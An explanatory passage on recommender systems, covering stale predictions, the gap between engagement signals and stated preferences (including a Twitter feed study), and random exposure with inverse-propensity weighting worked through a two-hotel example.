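Old behaviour can also be a poor guide to what someone wants now. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, using predictions that were 24 hours old reduced accuracy by 31% for short-term engagement, but by at most 4% for long-term taste, even with a longer delay. A service that predicts what someone will watch tonight therefore needs today's actions, and another year of history is a poor substitute.

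### Engagement and stated preference

The live tests above count purchases and daily users, which are easy to measure but not the same as satisfaction. The developer decides which behaviour counts as a sign of preference. At Netflix, for example, the training method can give more weight to titles that people finished or watched for longer. This reduces the influence of some accidental clicks, but people can also finish a programme and regret watching it.

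In a 2023 experiment on Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked users about posts that the platform's engagement-based algorithm had picked for them and posts from a chronological feed. The algorithm's picks contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it had picked. A model could therefore predict clicks very accurately and still be wrong about which posts people want to see. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown people more of their own side's views.

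Stated preferences are much scarcer than clicks and have their own errors, since people may give the answer they think they should. A service could train a model on its logs to learn the general patterns, then correct it with a smaller number of survey answers. Similarly, reward models trained first on forum votes needed fewer careful comparisons.

### Showing some items at random

A service can reduce exposure bias by choosing some of what it shows at random. An ordinary A/B test doesn't do this, because the system still decides what people see within each group. If the travel site picked a hotel at random for 1% of its million visitors, about 5,000 people would see each hotel, regardless of what the model predicted about them. If the true booking rate were 5%, each hotel's estimated rate would typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points.

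The site can also keep favouring hotel A, as long as it records the probability of showing each hotel to each visitor. It counts each booking as one divided by that probability. A booking of a hotel that the visitor had a 90% chance of seeing counts as about 1.1 bookings, and one with a 10% chance counts as ten. This gives 50,000 for each hotel, which correctly shows that they are equally popular. The correction becomes unreliable when probabilities are very small, because a single booking of a hotel with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being shown counts as 10,000 bookings. It doesn't work for hotels that had no chance of being shown.

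Showing items at random is easier with two hotels than with a large catalogue. A million random exposures across 100 million items would leave at least 99% of the items not randomly shown, so the model must still learn from features that items share. Random exposure also costs the service money and gives users worse suggestions. It doesn't make rare decisions, such as taking out a mortgage, more common either.
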